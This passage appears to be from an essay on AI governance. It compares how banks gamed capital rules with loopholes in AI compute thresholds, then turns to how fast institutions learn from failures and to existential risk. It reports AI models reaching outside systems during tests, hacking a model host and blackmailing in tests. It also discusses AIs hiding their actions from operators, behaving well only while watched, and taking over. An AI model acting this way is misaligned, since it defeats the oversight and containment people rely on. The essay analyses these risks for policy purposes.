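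Conduits seem to have been popular because they saved capital, and not just for other reasons such as the profits to be made on mortgages at the time. Banks with less equity relative to their assets made more use of the guarantees that saved capital, but not of those that gave investors almost the same protection without saving any. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold as much capital against loans in a conduit as against loans on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

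Regulators could close this route, and two countries did. Spain still had a banking crisis, because its savings banks, the *cajas*, lost their money on ordinary property loans.

### Managing the number that the rule uses

Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to fix the crude categories of Basel I. A large bank could use its own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and hold less capital against loans to safer borrowers. Supervisors had to approve each model first. The obvious danger was that banks would underestimate the risk.

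Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested for this in *The limits of model-based regulation*. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, over several years, so at 45 German banks the bank's estimates determined the capital requirement for some loans but not yet for others. Many companies borrowed from more than one of these banks, and each bank estimated the chance that the company would default. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare estimates for the same company in the same year, using the central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million.

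The estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower where it determined the capital requirement than where it did not. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The averages for all the loans between 2008 and 2012 show the same pattern, but they are a cruder comparison.

| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
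| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans that they reported as safer, which suggests that someone at the banks knew these loans were riskier than reported. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

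Bad luck in a recession can't easily explain the result, since the same banks' other estimates were about right or slightly too cautious. The order in which supervisors approved the models can't easily explain it either, because they approved the better ones first. Banks that were shorter of capital also reported lower risks for the same company than other banks did.

However, banks don't seem to have simply entered lower estimates. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud. A bank can get this result by favouring borrowers whom its model happens to rate as safer than they are, or by giving its loan officers no reason to record bad news that the model would miss.

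This is an example of Goodhart's law, the same economist's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. AI developers face a version of it when a model behaves well mainly in tests. The banking version requires only that an organisation gains from a flattering result, and can occur without any deception by the model.

### AI rules based on training compute

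The main AI laws identify the most capable models by training compute, the number of calculations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

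Compute is reasonable to measure because developers know the figure before they finish training and can't easily hide a very large data centre. But it is a proxy for a model's ability, which can also come from other sources.

Developers can use distillation to make a capable model that stays below the thresholds. They train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, which takes far less computing than training the large model did. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations and the small one 5 × 10^24, the small one is below both thresholds even if it has most of the skills that worried legislators. The AI Act's preamble says that computing used to generate training data counts toward the total, but does not mention the computing used to train the model that generated the data. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a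 frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing.

A developer or user can also spend more computing when the model is at work. A model that solves a hard problem in 2 per cent of its attempts has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

If a program can check the answers, as it often can in coding or hacking, the user gets a much more capable system with no extra training. Neither threshold counts the computing used to produce those answers.

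Developers use both techniques routinely, so ability can clearly grow without crossing a threshold. But there is no public case of a developer using them to stay below one. For now, this kind of avoidance is only a possibility, whereas the use of conduits and of risk models that understated risk is documented in detail.

That is only mildly reassuring, because the leading developers' best models are almost certainly above the thresholds anyway, and testing and paperwork cost little compared with training such a model. By contrast, a bank held $7.2 million less capital for every $100 million of loans it put in a conduit. By Goodhart's reasoning, developers have stayed inside the perimeter because complying is still cheap. A rule that delayed a model's release by months, or blocked it altogether, would better test whether they would stay.

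According to its guidance, the European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute, and how independently the model acts or which tools it uses may be decisive. This covers distilled models in principle, but the Commission has to notice them first. The details of the compute rule also need work. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, reported that the Commission's research arm had proposed methods for counting compute and tests of when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers might be able to get around both, for instance by releasing a series of small updates.

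### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can make extensive use of a model without selling it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, is particularly concerned about companies having such models do AI research autonomously.

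People disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers systems that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is "placed on the market" or "put into service". Apollo Research argues that internal use puts a system into service, so the exemption ends on the first day of real use. It also argues that the Act may apply when staff in the EU use the output of a system running abroad.

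The main difficulty with this argument is that the Act treats systems and models differently. Its definition of putting something into service includes a company's own use, but applies to AI systems, meaning finished tools. The duties on general-purpose models apply to models placed on the market. Lawyers on either side can cite the same paragraph of the preamble. It says that these duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal purposes that affect nobody's rights, but the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

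A separate exemption covers models that a company developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A company could claim this exemption for a model that only does AI research, which is the use Apollo worries about most. But the word "sole" would make the claim hard to sustain once the company also used the model to write code for a product or planned to sell the model.

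Accidents during testing are another grey area. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside organisation's system during a test. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as a trial meant to gather data outside a simulation. It is unclear whether that definition includes a simulation that someone connected to the internet by mistake.

Internal use is well documented, but whether European law has a gap there is arguable. Nobody has shown that a company kept a model internal to escape the Act, and companies have other reasons to hold a model back, including safety. California's law is clearer because it requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in their safety plans and to send summaries of their assessments to the state.

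Limited releases have already caused some friction. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the company declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, citing short notice. It also reported that the Commission said it would secure access if needed once its enforcement powers began in August. The problem was mainly that those powers had not yet started, rather than that the rules didn't cover the model. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now demand evaluations of general-purpose models offered in the EU and fine a company merely for refusing to provide information.

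### Rules that are harder to get round

Moving activity outside a rule can have benefits. Kane, who has little sympathy for bankers, accepts that almost every form of shadow banking brings society some benefit, because the same innovations that exploit the rules also produce better or cheaper services. Money market funds paid small savers a market return that legal caps on deposit rates had denied them, and Barr himself calls those caps outdated. Distillation likewise makes AI cheaper to run, and the exemption for testing lets developers look for dangerous behaviour before release, when it is best to find it.

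The conduits differ from these cases because the risk stayed where it was. A regulator could therefore ask whether a new arrangement reduces the risk or only the number that the rule uses. Regulators had read the conduits' guarantees, which showed that only the number had fallen.

Regulators can also rely less on any one number. Acharya and Schnabl, in *How Banks Played the Leverage "Game"*, recommend that supervisors look at several features of a bank's balance sheet, because a rule based on a single measure is easy to game. Goodhart would extend regulation to any financial firm that borrows heavily, whatever it calls itself. He also admits that economists know little about measuring a firm's importance to the financial system, so regulators end up using size. AI laws based on compute and revenue have the same weakness.

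A more ambitious approach is to state the result a developer must achieve and leave the method open. A duty to keep a system safe would apply however the developer had made it capable. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles for the most advanced AI, because detailed rules would soon be out of date and encourage box-ticking. They want regulators and outside experts to watch closely how companies comply, and expect the rules to become more specific over time.

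The German evidence is a problem for this approach. Basel II also tried to regulate the underlying concern, the risk of each loan, but it let banks decide how to measure that risk. Behn and colleagues conclude that simple rules with less discretion may work better. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI regulators have limited expertise and that developers' incentives differ from the public's, which was roughly the position of a German supervisor facing a bank with more than a hundred models. Their recommendation depends on building up expert regulators quickly, because without them a broad principle would leave developers to judge their own compliance.

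Regulating whole firms requires less judgement from the regulator. If training one model above the threshold brought all of a company's models under supervision, the company could not escape it by distilling a smaller model, using more computing when a model runs, or keeping its best model internal. The remaining way out would be for users to move to a separate company outside the perimeter, as savers did in the 1970s. That company could distil the model, or download one that its developer had published, and offer much the same abilities.

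## Whether learning can keep pace with change

Every step in learning from a failure takes time, including closing loopholes. A ten-year learning cycle may be short enough for an industry that changes slowly, but not for one that changes fundamentally before the cycle ends. People can speed up some stages of the cycle, but others depend on events that nobody controls.

### How long finance has taken

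| | Panic of 1907 | Savings and loan crisis | Crisis of 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | October 1907 | Heavy losses from about 1980 | September 2008 |
| Official inquiry reports | January 1912 | July 1993 | January 2011 |
| Main laws | December 1913 | August 1989 and December 1991 | July 2010 |
| Time from failure to law | 6 years | 9 and 12 years | 22 months |
| Remedy in operation | November 1914 | December 1992, for the early-closure rule | Still incomplete in December 2026 |
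| First severe test | 1930 | 2008 | None yet on the same scale |

The failure in 1907 was obvious because depositors were queuing in the street, but explaining it took much longer. Congress set up a commission in May 1908, waited more than three years for its final report and then argued for almost two more. Within seven months of the panic, it did pass a stopgap law that let groups of banks issue emergency notes.

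In the savings and loan crisis, learning stalled at an earlier stage. Rising interest rates had made much of the industry insolvent by the early 1980s, but the accounts recorded old mortgages at the amount lent rather than at what a buyer would pay, which made the losses easy to ignore. Politicians and regulators spent most of the nine years before the 1989 law putting off the cost, and comparatively little of that time working out what had gone wrong.

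Congress was much quicker after 2008. It saved time partly by passing the Dodd-Frank Act six months before the official inquiry reported. It also left much of the work to regulators, who were slower. They agreed on the first version of Basel III in December 2010 and the last parts in December 2017. In early December 2026, more than 18 years after Lehman Brothers failed, American regulators had still not adopted their version of those last parts.

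The longest stage is usually the wait for a real test, which politicians can't shorten by working harder. The Federal Reserve had been open for about 16 years before the bank failures of the 1930s, and the early-closure rule had been in force for about as long when the 2008 crisis came.

### How long AI takes

| Stage | Example | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Claude's access to outside systems during tests | 3 to 7 months |
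| Diagnosis | The same incidents | 6 weeks from the first announcement |
| Remedy | Broader alignment training after the blackmail tests | About 6 months |
| Change in company practice | Limits on internet access during tests | Weeks |
| Law | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | More than 3 years |

Technical work on AI is much faster than the equivalent work in finance, but detection is the weak point, and other companies besides Anthropic have had trouble with it. The blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company noticed this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

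Companies can also be slow to recognise how capable their models have become. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the point at which AI starts to speed up AI research substantially. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. When METR published the review in November, almost four months later, even evaluators with access to confidential data could not say for certain whether they had.

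AI legislation takes about as long as banking legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, without specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them started a year later. California was faster, passing its 2025 law a year after the governor vetoed a broader bill. Neither law was a response to an AI disaster, so we can't infer from these times how fast a frightened legislature would move.

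### How much AI changes in the meantime

METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the number of doublings during a delay is the delay in months divided by 3.6.

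| Delay | Comparable to | Doublings | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | A quick change in company practice | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | The slowest detection of a 2026 incident | 1.9 | About 4 times |
| 2 years | Slightly longer than from the failure of Lehman Brothers to Dodd-Frank | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| 6 years | From the panic of 1907 to the Federal Reserve Act | 20 | About 1 million times |

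Public models can now do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would raise that to well over a year of full-time work. A millionfold increase would raise it to about 14,000 years, which isn't a sensible forecast. The last row shows only that nobody can extend the trend over the time Congress took to act after 1907.

Task length does not measure danger either. A model that can work alone for a week is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can work for half a week, because danger also depends on what the model is inclined to do, what it can access and who is monitoring it. The calculation gives a rough estimate of how far the systems will have advanced before a lesson takes effect.

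The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. Within that margin, two years would cover between 6.1 and 7.4 doublings. The task lengths were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is equivalent to only about four months of progress.

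A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. It found that, at a success rate of 80 per cent, the forecast task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. It also found that the gap was growing. A constant 33-fold gap would only put real work about 18 months behind the benchmark, but a growing gap would mean that ability in real work is doubling more slowly and institutions have more time than the table implies.

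Progress could also speed up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

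### Whether small failures will come first

A fast pace would matter less if mild failures reliably came before dangerous ones. Paul Christiano's case for gradual progress suggests that they will. He argues that someone will have a very powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one, and that AI's usefulness should grow fairly steadily because companies are trying to make it useful. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds a reason to release models along the way. If a cautious company holds a model back, a competitor may release something similar later, and the public then faces a bigger jump in ability with less prior experience.

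Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that there will be weaker precursors but doubts that they will be useful warnings. In a written discussion with Christiano in 2021, he imagined an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators. It would have good reason to behave, because they would catch it if it misbehaved. A slightly better AI that could hide everything would have no such reason. A gradual improvement in ability would therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour, and the operators may have mistaken the earlier system's caution for good character. Yudkowsky also argued that an attack like that of 11 September 2001 need not follow a smaller one, and that even if it did, the world would not have reacted to the smaller one in proportion.

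The incidents of 2026 support Christiano on one point, because AI models caused small, real failures before any large one. They also left plenty of evidence in their transcripts. But this offers little reassurance about a model that is trying to hide, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about.

Even if the warnings come, institutions may not act on them. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, treats COVID-19 as an early test of this. Krakovna argues that governments had the main advantages people expect from a slow takeoff: experience of earlier epidemics such as SARS, at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, and enough evidence to agree early that the problem was serious. Most made poor use of these advantages. The lessons of SARS did not apply well to a virus that people could spread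 without symptoms. Western governments mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment during that month, and as late as March 2020 many people dismissed the disease as similar to flu.

One objection is that a pandemic moves much faster than a slow takeoff. Most governments took major action on COVID-19 within about two months. If infections double every three days, they double 20 times in two months, so that response is far too slow. At METR's rate of AI progress, two months is about half a doubling, so governments that reacted to AI as quickly as to COVID-19 would be doing very well. But a pandemic fills hospitals, which forces governments to make a decision, and AI may never produce an event that does the same.

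Another objection is that the causes of misalignment may stay much the same as AI becomes more powerful, even if the consequences get worse. The AI that went round in circles in a boat race has the same basic fault as a far more capable AI that exploits a flaw in its grading, so researchers could study the fault in the weaker system. Krakovna, however, expects more advanced systems to have new properties that make old remedies harder to apply. A model that learns to recognise tests is like a disease that spreads without symptoms, because methods that relied on seeing the fault stop working. Both views have some support, because only some of Anthropic's training carried over to new situations.

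Krakovna later added that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that institutions improve with practice, at least when the new warning resembles the old one. Some countries still banned travel after Omicron was spreading inside their borders, though they knew by then that such bans came too late to work. The pattern in banking is similar, where narrow lessons have lasted better than general ones.

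Christiano no longer seems to think that gradual progress will give people enough time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better. This is compatible with his earlier view, because even the takeoff he called slow would be very fast by ordinary standards.

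Cotra (2026) writes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who are less worried about AI also expect AGI soon, but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If they are right, governments would have time to learn about harms that depend on new factories, laboratories or machines, but less time to learn about harms that a model could do over the internet or inside the company that built it.

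### Using AI to speed up the learning

Learning might keep pace if AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else. The hope that each model will help align the next depends on two claims from *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*: that building an AI that helps with alignment research should be much easier than solving alignment, and that checking research should be easier than producing it. The automated experiments by Chen and colleagues are early evidence that the approach works for failures researchers can already measure.

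It is less clear that AI can speed up the safety research that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, a large part of safety research, and that its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is improving fastest at work that a computer can check, and alignment includes a lot of work that it can't. If this continues, AI will speed up capability research more than safety research, and the gap between them will grow.

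Companies could compensate by putting more resources into safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare two sources of computing power for this. A company can take it from customers, who then get worse service, or from capability research, which also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to a still very high 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger was lower to begin with. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. This suggests that companies could get most of the benefit without slowing capability research, but the result depends on an assumed rate at which computing power turns into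 safety knowledge, and nobody knows that rate.

Faster research would do little to speed up the stages that depend on politics. Suppose that finding, explaining and fixing a fault takes 6 months, and passing and applying a law takes another 24. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, the whole cycle shrinks from 30 months to 24.6. A company that could fix the fault on its own would need only about 18 days. AI assistance therefore helps most where developers are willing to act without being told to.

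### The delays of November 2026

The alternative is to slow AI down. At the end of November, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a law that would include a waiting period (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the next generation. Amodei also said that Anthropic would try a voluntary 14-day version. Separately, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

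The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures in the table come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. They are medians from a wide range of outcomes and assume that companies apply the wait to every new model throughout takeoff.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
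| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so its similar results are not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, while Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

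Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the later training run with better methods. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can set a company back against its competitors and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

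For iterative alignment, however, what people learn during the delay also matters. Anthropic took about six weeks to publish a detailed diagnosis of its summer incidents, so a training delay of that length could be long enough to understand one known problem and change the next model accordingly. Fourteen days is shorter than almost every stage in the AI table. Even 90 days would barely have covered the faster of the two detection times and would have ended months before the slower one. The delay would still help if testers used it to look for faults before the new model began to influence its successors.

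In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that Anthropic would need six more generations of models after AI began improving itself in earnest, which he considers optimistic. The waits would then total only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, all of these delays are too long for legislators to complete a cycle in time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. If a serious AI failure happened in December 2026 and Congress responded as fast as it did after Lehman Brothers failed, the law would pass in October 2028. The forecast could easily be wrong. In *Updates from METR report*,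 Davidson (2026) also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks a shortage of computing power could still prevent progress from accelerating afterwards.

Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he believes careful companies can make the risk very small. They disagree largely about how many learning cycles alignment still needs, which can't be determined from banking or from the AI incidents so far.

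Governments could save time by preparing before they need to act. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Banking has a precedent for such preparation. When war broke out in Europe in August 1914, the Federal Reserve had not yet opened, but American banks could issue emergency currency within days because Congress had passed a stopgap law authorizing it six years earlier.

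## Whether every failure can be survived

Trial and error works only if someone survives to apply the lesson, however long AI developers have to learn. Every banking crisis has left people who could do so, though the usual figures understate the damage some crises did.

### What banking crises have cost

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including a few borderline cases. It measures the damage from a crisis by adding up how far output fell short of its earlier trend over four years, as a percentage of one year's output. A country that produced 92 instead of 100 in each of those years would lose 32 per cent. The median loss is 31.75 per cent in high-income countries and 10.8 per cent elsewhere. Governments' direct spending on bank rescues was smaller, with medians of 6.7 per cent of GDP in high-income countries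 and 7.5 per cent in the others.

Banks did not cause all of this damage, since most of the crises new in this edition began with a shock outside banking, such as the fall in oil prices that started in late 2014. Some crises were also far worse than the medians. In Lebanon, where a crisis began in 2019 and the authorities restricted withdrawals, the financial system lost about $70 billion, more than three times the country's GDP in 2022.

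About two-thirds of the crises ended in less than five years, but in this database a crisis ends when output and lending start growing again. Regaining lost income takes longer. Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, studied 100 crises between 1857 and 2013 and found that income per person took an average of about eight years to return to its previous peak. In 45 of the crises, the economy shrank again before it had recovered.

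| Crisis | Fall in income per person | Years from the old peak to full recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median of the 100 | 8.8% | 6.5 |
| Germany, 1931 | 17.8% | 7 |
| United States, 1929 | 28.6% | 10 |
| Chile, 1926 | 46.6% | 16 |

*The Aftermath of Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2009) reports that unemployment rose by an average of 7 percentage points over nearly five years in a group of severe crises. In the American Depression it rose by more than 20 points. However, Equitable Growth's *Are recoveries from financial crises always slow?* describes research on rich countries by Christina and David Romer that questions whether slow recovery is a general rule.

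Hitler was dictator by the time German incomes had recovered from a crisis that looks milder in the table than America's. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, tested whether the banking crisis had helped him. Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, failed in July 1931. In cities that depended more on it, incomes fell by 7.8 percentage points more than the average fall of 14 points. These cities had been no more inclined to vote Nazi before the crisis, but afterwards Danatbank's presence raised the party's vote share by as much as 2.9 points. In places with a long history of anti-Semitism, the increase was 6 points.

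Economic hardship does not fully explain the surge in Nazi votes after Danatbank failed. The failure of another large bank, Dresdner Bank, did similar economic damage without the same surge. Newspapers had singled out Danatbank and its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, which suited Nazi propaganda. After 1933, the cities hit hardest by Danatbank's failure also saw more attacks on synagogues and more deportations of Jews.

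The study shows that a banking crisis can contribute to a disaster far worse than any loss of income. It does not show that Hitler would have failed without the bank's collapse, because an extra 2.9 points was only about 15 per cent of the party's average gain between 1930 and 1932. When people call banking crises survivable, they mean that humanity survived them, but many people died in what followed this one, and German democracy ended.

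All of these studies also required someone to survive to carry them out. This hardly distorts findings about banking, since there is no obvious way for a bank failure to end humanity by itself. But if a kind of failure did kill everyone, nobody would be left to record it. A historian's list would therefore contain only recoveries, however dangerous the failures had been.

### Bostrom and the limits of trial and error

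The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this problem central to the study of extreme risks. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguishes terminal disasters from endurable ones, which people can recover from or at least cope with. He counts even major global recessions as endurable, along with a decade of Nazi-style rule. He adds that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that such a regime could be terminal for the people it persecuted. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Some people could therefore still be alive after an existential disaster, for example if they had permanently lost control to an AI.

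Bostrom argues that people learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents because these happened many times and the survivors changed what they did. Nobody can learn from an existential disaster in this way, so people have to foresee it and pay for prevention before they have seen any harm. He expects them to find this hard because they have never witnessed such a disaster and because everybody benefits from preventing one, including those who contribute nothing.

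This is hard to dispute, but it applies only to the final, irrecoverable failure. It leaves open how likely that failure is and how much people could learn from the failures before it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that an accident with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone and leave no one to learn from it. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded. Those accidents killed the crew, but other engineers were still ashore, and engineering matured partly through such accidents.

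They also doubt that earlier warnings would help, citing the tourist submersible Titan. Its operator, OceanGate, said that sensors in the hull would reveal any weakness. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. The Titan made a few more deep dives, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use to people without a theory of what they mean, and that AI companies are in this position.

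The OceanGate example only partly fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The company's director of marine operations warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring would not be enough, and the company fired him. He understood the danger but had no power to stop the dives, which resembles what happened with Raghuram Rajan's warning about banks. Yudkowsky and Soares think the understanding is also missing with AI.

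*Will there be warning shots?* contrasts AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to probable causes, including a cabin full of pure oxygen and worn insulation on a wire near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, however, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare and never finds out exactly what went wrong.

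Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this in August 2025, and it now looks a little too harsh, because Anthropic's researchers have traced their models' blackmail to a gap in the safety training. But the researchers inferred this by comparing training methods, and could not point to a fault inside the model as NASA could point to a wire.

### A simple model of repeated failures

A small calculation helps to show where people disagree. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers is an estimate of the real risk. Suppose each AI failure has a chance q of being irrecoverable, meaning that people permanently lose the ability to correct it. The chance of surviving n failures is then:

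(1 − q)^n

If each failure independently has a probability q of being unsurvivable, the chance of surviving 20 failures is about 82 per cent when q is 1 per cent and about 36 per cent when q is 5 per cent.

This assumes that nobody learns anything and that AI doesn't become more capable. To include both, let each lesson multiply q by r, and each gain in capability multiply it by g. If a lesson halves the danger, r is 0.5. If the next model's greater ability raises the danger by 60 per cent, g is 1.6. Together they multiply q by 0.8 after each failure, so it falls from 5 per cent to 4, then to 3.2, and so on. The chance of surviving the whole series is:

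(1 − q) × (1 − q·rg) × (1 − q·(rg)²) × …

The table starts with q at 5 per cent.

| rg | Chance of surviving 20 failures | Chance of surviving if the failures never stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 78% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 36% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 4% | 0 |

Trial and error becomes safer over time only if rg is below 1. If rg is exactly 1, people learn just fast enough to offset the growth in capability, and an irrecoverable failure is certain to happen eventually.

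When learning goes well, most of the danger comes early. With rg at 0.8, the total risk is 22 per cent, about 16 points of which come from the first five failures. Halving q before the first failure, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, raises long-run survival from 78 to 88 per cent. So even someone confident that developers will learn quickly has good reason to want careful preparation.

Supporters of iterative alignment believe that q is tiny for current models and that r is well below 1. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly dispute r, because they expect lessons from weak AI to do little to make superintelligent AI safer. They would also reject the smooth curve, because they think q is close to zero while AIs are too weak to defeat their developers and close to 1 for the first AI that can. If 20 failures carried no risk and the next had a 90 per cent chance of being irrecoverable, humanity's chance of surviving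 all 21 would be 10 per cent, and nothing in the first 20 would have revealed the danger.

The evidence from banking on r is mixed. Deposit insurance greatly and permanently reduced one danger. But banks that did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again in 2008, and in the study by Kim, Kim and Miner, a bank's first few recoveries seemed to make it more likely to fail, which would put r above 1. People learn nothing from a failure they don't notice, so r stays at 1 while capability keeps growing. Humanity could survive learning so poorly from bank failures because q was practically zero.

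### Learning from small failures

Failures vary in size, and people may be able to learn enough from small ones before a large one arrives. Bostrom accepts a version of this in a footnote, noting that small meteor impacts help us estimate the probability of one that could destroy a species. Banking crises also vary greatly in severity. France lost 0.8 per cent of its income per person in the crisis of 1907, less than a fiftieth of Chile's loss after 1926, and dozens of crises fell between the two.

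In the model, a small failure carries almost no risk but can still reduce the risk from later ones. If capability stayed the same, ten harmless failures that each cut q by a fifth would lower it from 5 to about 0.5 per cent before the first dangerous failure.

Learning from small failures how to prevent large ones depends on both having the same cause. A large meteor obeys the same physics as a small one, and some AI failures, such as reward hacking, may also have the same cause whether they are small or large. But an AI failure may be irrecoverable because the AI has become able to defeat the people correcting it, and they can't learn what happens then from a weaker AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the warnings may never look proportionate to the danger.

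Researchers can still test parts of the problem on weaker systems, such as whether a model accepts being shut down or whether its test environment contains it. The incidents of 2026, when Claude models reached outside systems during tests, did little harm and showed Anthropic how its precautions had failed. However, the people running those tests had thought the tests were safer than they were, so a developer can't assume q is zero just because a trial is meant to be contained.

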